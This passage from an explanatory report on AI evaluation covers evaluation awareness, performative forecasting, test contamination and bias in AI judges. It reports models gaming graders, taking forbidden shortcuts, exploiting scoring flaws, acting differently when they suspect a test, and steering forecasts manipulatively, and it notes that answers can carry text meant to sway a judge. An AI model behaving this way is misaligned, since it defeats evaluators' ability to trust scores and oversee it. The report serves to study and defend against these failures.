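If there is no gap between the two versions, the system may have left the grader alone, it may have attacked the grader and failed, or both versions may leak in the same way, for example because the solutions are online. A few deliberately unsolvable tasks can expose such a leak, since any pass on them must be false. But a system that cannot succeed honestly may try harder to cheat, and AISI's most striking case came from a task that was impossible by accident, so unsolvable tasks are a poor guide to the cheating rate on ordinary ones.

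### Answers that influence the judge

Running the system and its grader on separate machines does not stop the answer itself from influencing the grader. An AI judge reads the whole text, so a confident tone, a claim to have checked the statute or a sentence addressed to the judge may affect the mark. A program that only compares two numbers does not have this problem. The system does not need to intend this influence, just as it does not need to intend to cheat when it reads an answer key, because its training may have rewarded whatever graders liked.

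The simplest protection is to give the judge less to read. The tax model can put its figure in a separate field so that ordinary code can compare it with the answer key, and the judge can mark only the explanations that code cannot handle. The evaluator should also tell the judge to ignore any instructions inside an answer, but a language model may not always follow that instruction.

An evaluator can easily check whether this works by having the judge mark 100 wrong answers twice, once in plain wording and once with an added claim that an expert has confirmed the answer. If the judge accepts 6 of the plain answers and 15 of those with the added claim, the unsupported claim has caused nine more wrong answers to pass. A higher score from this judge could then mean only that a system is more persuasive.

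### When the system suspects a test

A system that cannot reach the grader may still notice that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A system can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it. But the score now describes a system that suspects a test, while the evaluator wants to know how the system behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The other 4% of runs are too few to show this. Out of 500 runs, they would be 20, and a system that misbehaves 14% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of not misbehaving in any of them. Those 20 runs may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having simpler tasks.

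A model's awareness that it is being tested is most a problem for tests of behaviour. This awareness doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks, such as tax law, although a model could deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that a system capable of deception could recognise tests, appear harmless in them and behave differently once released.

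It is less clear how much models change their behaviour in practice when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The models worked on long tasks and had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and the true objective and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective.

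In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. The result is also compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line reveals both that the task is a test and what it measures.

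The same post gives a reason to distrust low cheating rates in obvious traps. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the traps in peralice's benchmark, but it exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

Developers have published more about how often models recognise tests than about how this changes the models' behaviour. For its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and concluded that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed. The audit makes Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is if awareness made the model more careful in those transcripts, but may make it look worse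 than it is if it reacted like the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

Evaluators can measure how much signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by running each scenario in several versions that differ only in those signs. One version might have no obvious signs, another might announce a test, and a third might also state the test's purpose. The evaluator should report the differences in results next to the score. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. Both matter because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

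Another approach is to build the test from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, starts with recent conversations between users and an existing model, stripped of identifying details. The new model is given the unchanged beginning of each conversation and continues it. This is harder for agents that send emails or run programs, because the evaluator has to simulate everything they interact with.

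### Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasting tests have a further weakness, because a forecast can affect the event it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. A forecast of a bank's collapse can cause a run on the bank, and a forecast of a traffic jam can keep drivers away and prevent it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review of the field, distinguish *learning* more about the world from *steering* the world towards one's forecasts. Both can reduce a forecaster's errors, but only learning is forecasting skill.

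Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People prefer to back campaigns that look likely to succeed, so if the system announces a probability p, the campaign succeeds with probability

0.1 + 0.8p

Announcing a forecast of 0 leaves the campaign with a 10% chance, and announcing a forecast of 1 gives it a 90% chance. The chance rises linearly between them, so announcing p gives a probability of 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the probability that results from announcing it. This requires p = 0.1 + 0.8p, so 0.2p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. No other forecast is still correct after people have read it. Perdomo and colleagues call a self-consistent forecast *performatively stable*.

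Now suppose that the evaluator scores forecasts by squared error, a standard method in which lower is better. The error is (1 − p)² if the campaign succeeds and p² if it fails. Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected error of

(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

| Announced forecast | Probability of success after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
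| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The self-consistent forecast has the worst expected score. Announcing 0 or 1 instead cuts the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.10, so a system trained to minimise that error would learn to push campaigns towards failure or success. Both get the same score, regardless of which outcome the backers would prefer. The track record would hardly reveal the problem, because 90% of the campaigns that the system called certain to succeed would do so, making it look like a good but slightly overconfident forecaster.

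Other standard scoring rules have the same problem. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, but in this example forecasts of about 0.04 or 0.96 still have a better expected score than 0.5. The strength of the forecast's influence matters more than the choice of rule. If the probability were 0.1 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.125, and announcing 0 instead would reduce the system's expected error only from 0.109 to 0.10.

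How the developer trains the system also matters. Suppose the developer repeatedly updates the forecast to match how often recent campaigns succeeded. A forecast of 0.9 produces a success rate of 0.82, a forecast of 0.82 produces 0.756, and the forecasts keep falling towards 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which such retraining reaches a stable forecast with nearly the lowest possible error. In this example, it reaches the forecast with the highest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies a range of influence strengths in which this happens. When error is squared and the effect is a straight line, as here, it happens if a one-point rise in the forecast raises the event's probability by between half a point and one point. Simple retraining would therefore produce an honest forecaster with a poor score, and a developer who selected systems by their scores would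 replace it with a manipulative one.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

One remedy is the *counterfactual oracle*, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and a counterfactual oracle chooses each answer as if nobody will ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism. After the oracle has answered, a separate part of the system hides a random share of the answers from users, for example 5% of forecasts. Only the hidden forecasts count towards the score, and users see the other 95%. The oracle cannot tell in advance which forecasts will count, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle gains nothing by influencing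 what happens after people read an answer, because this no longer affects its reward.

Suppose the campaign would succeed with probability 0.3 if nobody saw a forecast. The oracle's best answer is then 0.3, and it no longer has an incentive to announce 0 or 1. But when users read the forecast, the probability of success becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34, so the published forecast is slightly too low.

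If an oracle gives a dam a 60% chance of failing and the warning leads engineers to repair it in time, the forecast looks inaccurate even though it helped prevent the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about risks want this kind of self-negating prophecy. An evaluator who scored the published forecasts would penalise the oracle for useful warnings.

The method also wastes most of the data, since only 20 of 400 forecasts would count. If they were all like the campaign forecast, the expected squared error would be 0.21, with a margin of about 0.08 in either direction, which is too wide to distinguish most competing systems. The paper's own variant hides answers only in the imagined world in which the oracle plans, so real users always get them. But the evaluator then has no hidden forecasts to check against real outcomes, and has to trust the oracle's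 model of what would have happened.

Hiding a forecast may not be enough if other forecasts are public. Another company may publish a similar forecast for the same campaign because its model shares priors with the one being evaluated, and backers will then respond much as they would have to the hidden forecast.

An evaluator who only wants to measure skill can seal every forecast until the event is over, using the commitments described earlier. All 400 forecasts then count. The counterfactual oracle is more useful when people need the forecasts for their decisions.

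Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits how much information an answer can contain. This protects users from long, persuasive text, but the oracle can still influence the crowdfunding campaign, where a single 0 or 1 is enough to change the outcome.

### Different scoring rules and competing forecasters

If people have to read the forecasts, the evaluator can try to change the forecaster's incentive instead. A scoring rule is called *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, assuming that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that this guarantee generally fails when forecasts do affect the event. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast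 as close as desired to a self-consistent one, meaning a forecast that matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for its effect. This is impossible in general for events with more than two possible outcomes.

The following rule, in which higher scores are better, works for the campaign:

- If the campaign succeeds, the score is e^(kp) × (1 + k(1 − p)).
- If it fails, the score is e^(kp) × (1 − kp).

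The evaluator chooses the number k. The best forecast is the true probability when there is no influence. With the influence in the example and k above 8, it is 0.5 + 4/k, which is 0.54 for k = 100 and 0.51 for k = 400.

The rule corrects the incentive, but its scores vary so much in size that it is nearly useless for comparing systems. With k = 100, a correct forecast of 0 earns 1 point and a correct forecast of 1 earns about 3 × 10⁴³, so an average over many questions would depend almost entirely on the few with the highest forecasts.

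A more practical approach is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies a decision maker who asks what would happen under each of several options and then picks one. A single forecaster scored on accuracy can gain by steering the choice towards whichever option is easiest to predict. Hudson proves that this incentive disappears when forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one forecaster's gain is always the other's loss. In a simple simulated environment, training with a zero-sum score improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that the forecasters had already learned.

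The same idea can work in the crowdfunding example. Suppose two systems forecast at the same time, backers respond to the average, and each system's reward is its rival's squared error minus its own. If both announce 0.5, both get zero. If one switches to 1, the average becomes 0.75 and the campaign's chance of success becomes 0.7. The system that switched then has an expected squared error of 0.30, compared with its rival's 0.25, so trying to influence the outcome lowers its expected reward from zero to −0.05. Announcing 0.5 is the best choice whatever the rival announces.

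This requires backers to give both forecasts similar weight. If they listen to only one system and its rival announces 0.5, the influential system can announce 1, raise the chance of success to 0.9 and beat its rival by 0.15. An evaluator can prevent this by publishing only the average of the two forecasts.

Competition does not correct shared errors. Two systems that make the same mistake both get zero, as they would if both were right. The evaluator therefore also needs ordinary accuracy scores and rivals with different training.

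### Questions the forecaster cannot affect

It is often easier to choose events that no forecaster or forecast can influence, such as the weather or a statistic that an agency has collected but not yet published, like last month's unemployment rate. Ordinary scoring rules then work as intended, and the evaluator can publish every forecast immediately. An unpublished statistic may leak, so the system should not have access to any source that could contain it.

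However, such questions cover only part of what users want to know. A system that forecasts rainfall well may be poor at forecasting elections or a product's success. For those subjects, the evaluator can seal the forecasts, but this only prevents them from influencing people who would otherwise read them. An agent with a payment account could still forecast that a crowdfunding campaign will succeed and then contribute to it. Between the forecast and the outcome, the evaluator should therefore withhold any accounts, tools or web access that the agent could use to affect the event, and should check the outside record for attempts to do so.

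## Choosing test material the models have not already learned

Moving the answer key to another machine does not help if the system learned the answers in training. This contamination does more harm when an AI judge was trained on the same pages, because the judge then marks the system's memorized answers as correct.

Suppose 40 of the tax developer's 500 questions come from an old exam that a website published with its answers, five of which are wrong. The model learned the page in training and repeats all 40 answers. A judge that learned from the same page and has no key passes all 40. With the lawyer's key, the judge would reject the five wrong answers but still pass the 35 correct ones that the model had memorized. To test whether the model can work out answers rather than recall them, the developer needs *held-out material*, which neither the model nor the judges could have learned in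 training.

### How little leaked information it takes

A model can learn the answer to a test question without having seen the question. If the question is whether a country will enter a recession, any later article about its economy may reveal the answer.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured this effect by training two copies of the same open model on nearly identical text. The text included between 0 and 64 news-style articles on each of 988 forecasting questions. One copy's articles stated how each event turned out, while the other's omitted the outcome.

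On questions with no articles, the two copies did about equally well. With one article, the first copy's mean squared error was about 0.01 lower than the second's. The difference grew to about 0.04 with 16 articles and 0.063 with 64. For comparison, always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. The first copy's advantage was greatest on the hardest questions. With 64 articles, it was 0.128 on the hardest fifth and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

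Even a vague memory of the outcome can spoil a test by removing most of the forecast error. Suppose a model with no leaked information gives an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error drops by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error.

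### Five kinds of held-out material

| Material | What the model cannot have learned | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | The exact questions and their answers | Experts' time, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions |
| Events after the training cutoff | The outcome | Waiting for the event, and newer models may learn the outcome |
| Invented worlds | The rules that hold there | Careful design and marking, and the test does not measure knowledge of the real world |
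| Unpublished results | The finding, if nobody has leaked it | Access to a laboratory and its cooperation |
| Old texts only, used to train a special model | Anything discovered later | Training a new model, which may differ greatly from those in use |

Private questions rule out memorised answers but not shared priors, so the tax model and its judge could still both use the outdated threshold. The questions are also hard to keep private, because testing a model over the internet sends them to the company that runs it. The evaluator needs an agreement that the company will not store them.

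Unpublished results can give an answer key that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* cites CASP, a long-running competition that checks predicted protein structures against crystal structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

The best-known proposal for the last kind comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He suggested giving an AI system all knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (recounted in Dong Zhang, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, 2026). The evaluator would already know the right answer, so would not have to wait for it.

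Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models are trained on, so if a model trained only on that text failed, the cause might be too little data instead of poor reasoning. A single modern footnote in a reprinted book could invalidate a success. The examiners also know the answer, so they would have to settle their prompts in advance to avoid steering the model towards it. Zhang and Stadie raise the related objection that, in forecasting, a model old enough not to have learned the answer to any test question would be too outdated to represent current models.

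### Predicting benchmark scores before and after the cutoff

Models can also learn the reputations of other AI systems, which matters when one model predicts how another will perform. The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, tests such predictions. Entrants estimate the probability that an AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly. The competition scores their predictions after they have seen 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's graded answers.

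In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) describe their entry, which asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate a system's overall accuracy before the system had answered anything. Claude saw the system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions. In trial runs of 39 cases on seven hidden benchmarks, the entry's mean squared error before the first answer was 0.199, compared with 0.250 for always guessing 50%.

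On seven public benchmarks outside the competition, Claude's estimates explained between 50% and 89% of the true differences in accuracy between systems. Nearly all of this knowledge came from the systems' names. Given only the names of two systems, Claude picked the more accurate one 81.7% of the time, and the full descriptions raised this only to 82.0%. In a smaller test that withheld the name, provider and release date, its estimates were hardly better than a constant guess.

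All seven benchmarks and the systems tested on them were older than Claude's training cutoff. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, Claude's estimates explained 49% of the variance between systems, but release dates alone explained 35%. Claude ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than a rule that ranks newer systems higher, with a 90% interval from −1 to 6.

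The 49% is not directly comparable with the earlier 50% to 89%, because Shan and colleagues used a different measure and gave Claude no sample questions for the newer benchmarks. Claude's advantage over release dates is more informative, and it nearly disappeared on those benchmarks. In a separate test on 44 systems released after the cutoff, Claude beat release dates by 8 points, but this advantage came from ranking systems by Anthropic and OpenAI against those of other developers. Within either group, Claude did no better than the dates.

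The results do not prove that Claude had memorised scores. Naming the benchmark barely changed its error, and general knowledge of which models are strong would produce much the same pattern. Either way, an AI that predicts evaluation results well may know little about the task, so its predictions need testing on new benchmarks and against a simple baseline such as release date.

### Physics in invented worlds

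Setting a test in an invented world can ensure that the models have not already learned the answers. Reworded logic puzzles and questions about random strings do this with less effort, but a whole world allows a longer test of reasoning.

Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three worlds. In the first, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a pushed block moves at full speed immediately and stops when the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs above. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup and the spin of a top.

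The models never saw these rules. They received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and went through four stages:

1. They worked out rules that explain the observations, without using a list of banned physics terms.
2. They rewrote the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply.
3. They predicted what would happen in new situations.
4. They reviewed their own work for errors.

Each stage ran in a new session that received only the final text of earlier stages. A trial passed if the first three stages were all correct. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised. Each model had five trials per world.

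| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The first row understates how well the models understood the physics. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three of them only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. By the standard used for Decay World, which ignored organisation, the totals would be 9, 6 and 0. Five trials per model are too few to rank the models.

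The mistakes are more informative than the totals because they show the models falling back on real physics. Gemini reverted to the real law, F = ma, in four of its five trials in the first world. In Decay World, the models never got the direction of a change wrong in 60 numerical predictions, but they calculated the amount from real physics in 23 of them. Most often they assumed that some hidden energy was decaying. For a spring that starts with a swing of 10 cm, the world's rule gives 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Energy is proportional to the square of the swing, so a model that applied the 1% loss to energy would get about 6 cm.

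Two models with this shared prior could agree on 6 cm and both be wrong. The models were also poor at noticing such slips. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the models' own reviews reported no earlier error.

The same prior could affect the judges. Zhang's two judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, came from the same families as two of the tested systems, and a human settled their disagreements. In the first fully audited round for each world, the human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes about Aristotle's physics, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 about F = mv and 12 of 18 about Decay World. Evaluators therefore cannot pick the better judge in one world and rely on it in another. The human reviewed only disputed verdicts, so a slip into real physics that both judges accepted would still count as correct.

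Textbooks describe Aristotle's physics, usually as a mistake, so it is not held-out material. It tests whether a model can set aside what it has learned. The other two worlds come closer to testing whether a model can reason without a memorised answer.

### Backtests that give away the outcome

Waiting for future events is slow, so researchers often *backtest* a forecaster. They ask it about events that have already happened and restrict it to information from before a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways information about the outcome can still reach the forecaster.

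Search engines can return information from after the cutoff date, even when the search is limited by date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize. The prize was announced in October, but the page carried a January date. Websites often update a page without changing its date, and sidebars and comments may be newer than the article.

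Removing such pages does not fully solve the problem, because today's search engine still ranks the old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ranking can therefore provide a clue about the pandemic even if none of the pages mentions it. A safer backtest searches an archive saved at the time, using simple word matching that does not draw on information from later events.

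The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest because its answer is already known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test is in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered by knowing that they had already been settled. Researchers can avoid this problem by including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

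Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar flaw, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on the dataset's yes-or-no questions by using such clues.

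### Private problems that a funder could read

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to test leading models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced its o3 model.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know about these terms, and Epoch AI admits that it should have been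 more open with them.

Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in a comment in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Besiroglu also cited the holdout set as a way to verify results independently. But Epoch AI stated that it was still finalising that set, so it could not yet have been used to check the announced scores.

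None of these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders cannot verify a verbal promise, and a developer can benefit from the solutions without training on them, for example by choosing the version of a model that solves the most problems. Even the holdout set is only partly secret, since anyone with the problem statements can try to solve them. The set also has only 50 problems. If a model solves a quarter of them, its score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the set would reveal only a large advantage on the other problems.

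### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

Unpublished results stop being held out if their owners have shared them with the model. A dispute centred on this possibility began in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a find in viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew the enzyme, but Anthropic presented a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside it as new. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did. About 950 Claude agents had searched for 21 hours with, in Anthropic's words, "only high-level direction from our scientists".

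Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the find matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, and that Mestre worried the information had been used to train later models.

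According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre later called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. Mestre thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team could not read those conversations. The company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), adds that the session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats.

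The records are good evidence of how Claude reached the result in that session, but they cannot show whether something in its training made it more likely to look there. The two findings could also match without a leak, because the repeats are in the viruses' DNA and two groups studying the same enzymes could both notice them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Knowledge shared within a field can also reach a model through the people who write its prompts, even if the developer never trains on private conversations.

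An outside examiner could search Claude's training data for the Copenhagen drafts. Anthropic could rerun the search for the repeats with a model whose training ended before the team first mentioned them to Claude. If that model found them too, the discovery would not have required the team's data, although a failure might only mean that the older model was weaker. The Copenhagen team could have protected its claim by publishing a timestamped commitment to its drafts.

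### Checking whether material is held out

A reader can first check that the answer became available only after the model's training ended. The safest limit is the model's release date, which Paleka and colleagues call a strict upper bound on the training cutoff, except where the developer later updates the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. A stated cutoff needs a margin of a few months. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. The same check applies to every AI judge that has no answer key.

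The evaluator should next list everyone who has seen the material, including its authors, funders and graders, and any companies whose models have processed it. For each, the evaluator should state whether they saw only the questions or also the answers, when they saw them, and what prevents them from using what they saw. If the evaluator cannot complete the list, readers should treat the material as public.

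Finally, the evaluator can compare scores on public and private questions. A system that does much better on the public ones may have learned them, but the public questions may also be easier. Comparing questions from before and after a training cutoff has a similar problem. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, because models know more about the period close to their cutoff.

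The solution is to also test a reference model whose training ended before the public questions appeared, so it cannot have learned them. Suppose the tested system and the reference model get the following scores.

| | Public questions | Private questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested system | 84% | 71% | 13 points |
| Reference model | 66% | 61% | 5 points |

The reference model's gap suggests that the public questions are about 5 points easier, which leaves 8 points that contamination might explain. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin of error is at most about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain those 8 points. With 250 in each set, the most that the tax developer's 500 questions allow, the margin could be as much as 11 points, and the result would be inconclusive.

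The reference model should also respond to differences in difficulty much as the tested system does. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched reference with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated contamination of one model rose, as they had expected with a poor match. With suitable references, the method can detect real contamination. On a public set of dated programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had an advantage of 9 to 10 percentage points on problems from just before their own cutoffs, compared with those from just after. Finding no gap is weaker evidence, since the private questions may also have leaked.

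## Choosing an AI judge that does not share the evaluated system's errors

An AI judge can share the errors of the system it evaluates even when the questions are held out. An answer key prevents this when a question has one correct figure, but an explanation of a tax rule or a piece of medical advice can be correct in many wordings. The evaluator then often has to rely on the judge's own knowledge, so the choice of judge can change the result.

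### Judges that mark their own answers

The evaluated system itself is the most obvious bad choice of judge. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own output *self-preference*. This tendency is hard to measure because when a judge ranks its own answer first, that answer may in fact be the best.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each answered 620 questions that US doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. If the other seven judges ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, that model's bias was two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In simulated consultations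 with patients, the bias was about half as large.

Other researchers doubt that judges favor their own answers because they wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may be unsure about a question it got wrong and choose its own wrong answer almost at random. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. Judges picked the substitute nearly as often as they had picked their own answer. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments, which mostly used older models.

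In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges had no information about the source. But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, even when the labels were false. Evaluators should therefore remove such labels, which takes almost no effort.

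In the medical study, hiding which model wrote each answer did not remove the bias, and showing the models' names reduced it slightly. This may be because a model applies the same judgments when it ranks answers as when it writes them. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it, and will also rank highly any answer that recommends it. If so, much of what looks like self-preference is shared error, and another model with the same judgments would be no better as a judge.

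### Relatives and teachers

Many evaluators choose a judge from the same family as the system being evaluated, meaning a different model in the same developer's series. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this practice with four families of older open models. No judge evaluated its own output, yet all four favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

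Looking only at how often a judge prefers answers from its own model family can miss this bias. The Yi judge preferred Yi's answers in 49.7% of comparisons, which looks neutral, but the other judges preferred those answers in only 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers in 62.0% of comparisons, which looks far more biased, but the other judges preferred them in 54.4%, so the difference was also 7.6 points.

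Familiar wording may explain part of the family effect. Text from the judges' own family was more predictable to them, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Separately, swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of cases, so evaluators should show each pair in both orders and average the results.

A judge from another company can still be related to the system if the judge wrote some of the system's training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives that name to the inflated scores that result when a judge is related to the model that generated the training text. The two are related if they are the same model, if one derives from the other, or if both belong to the same family.

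Researchers measured leakage, a judge's bias toward models trained on its own answers, by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then compared these students in pairs, with the students' two teachers as judges. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students based on Qwen 2.5, the leakage score was 27.9%. If the students were equally good, this score would mean that each teacher picked its own student in 64% of comparisons. Leakage increased with the teacher's share of the student's training data.

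For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero. This may mean that neither judge was biased, but the score only measures differences between the two judges, so it would also be near zero if both had the same bias. The comparisons by Ansari and Awuni have the same limitation. Detecting a mistake that all the judges make requires ground truth.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

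*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of similarity called *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA. CAPA compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. The calculation for multiple-choice questions has three steps.

1. *Observed agreement.* For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and add up the products for all the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If each model simply picks one option, this is the share of questions on which they pick the same one.
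2. *Expected agreement.* Imagine two independent models with the same accuracies, a₁ and a₂, that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With k options per question, they agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).
3. *The ratio.* CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

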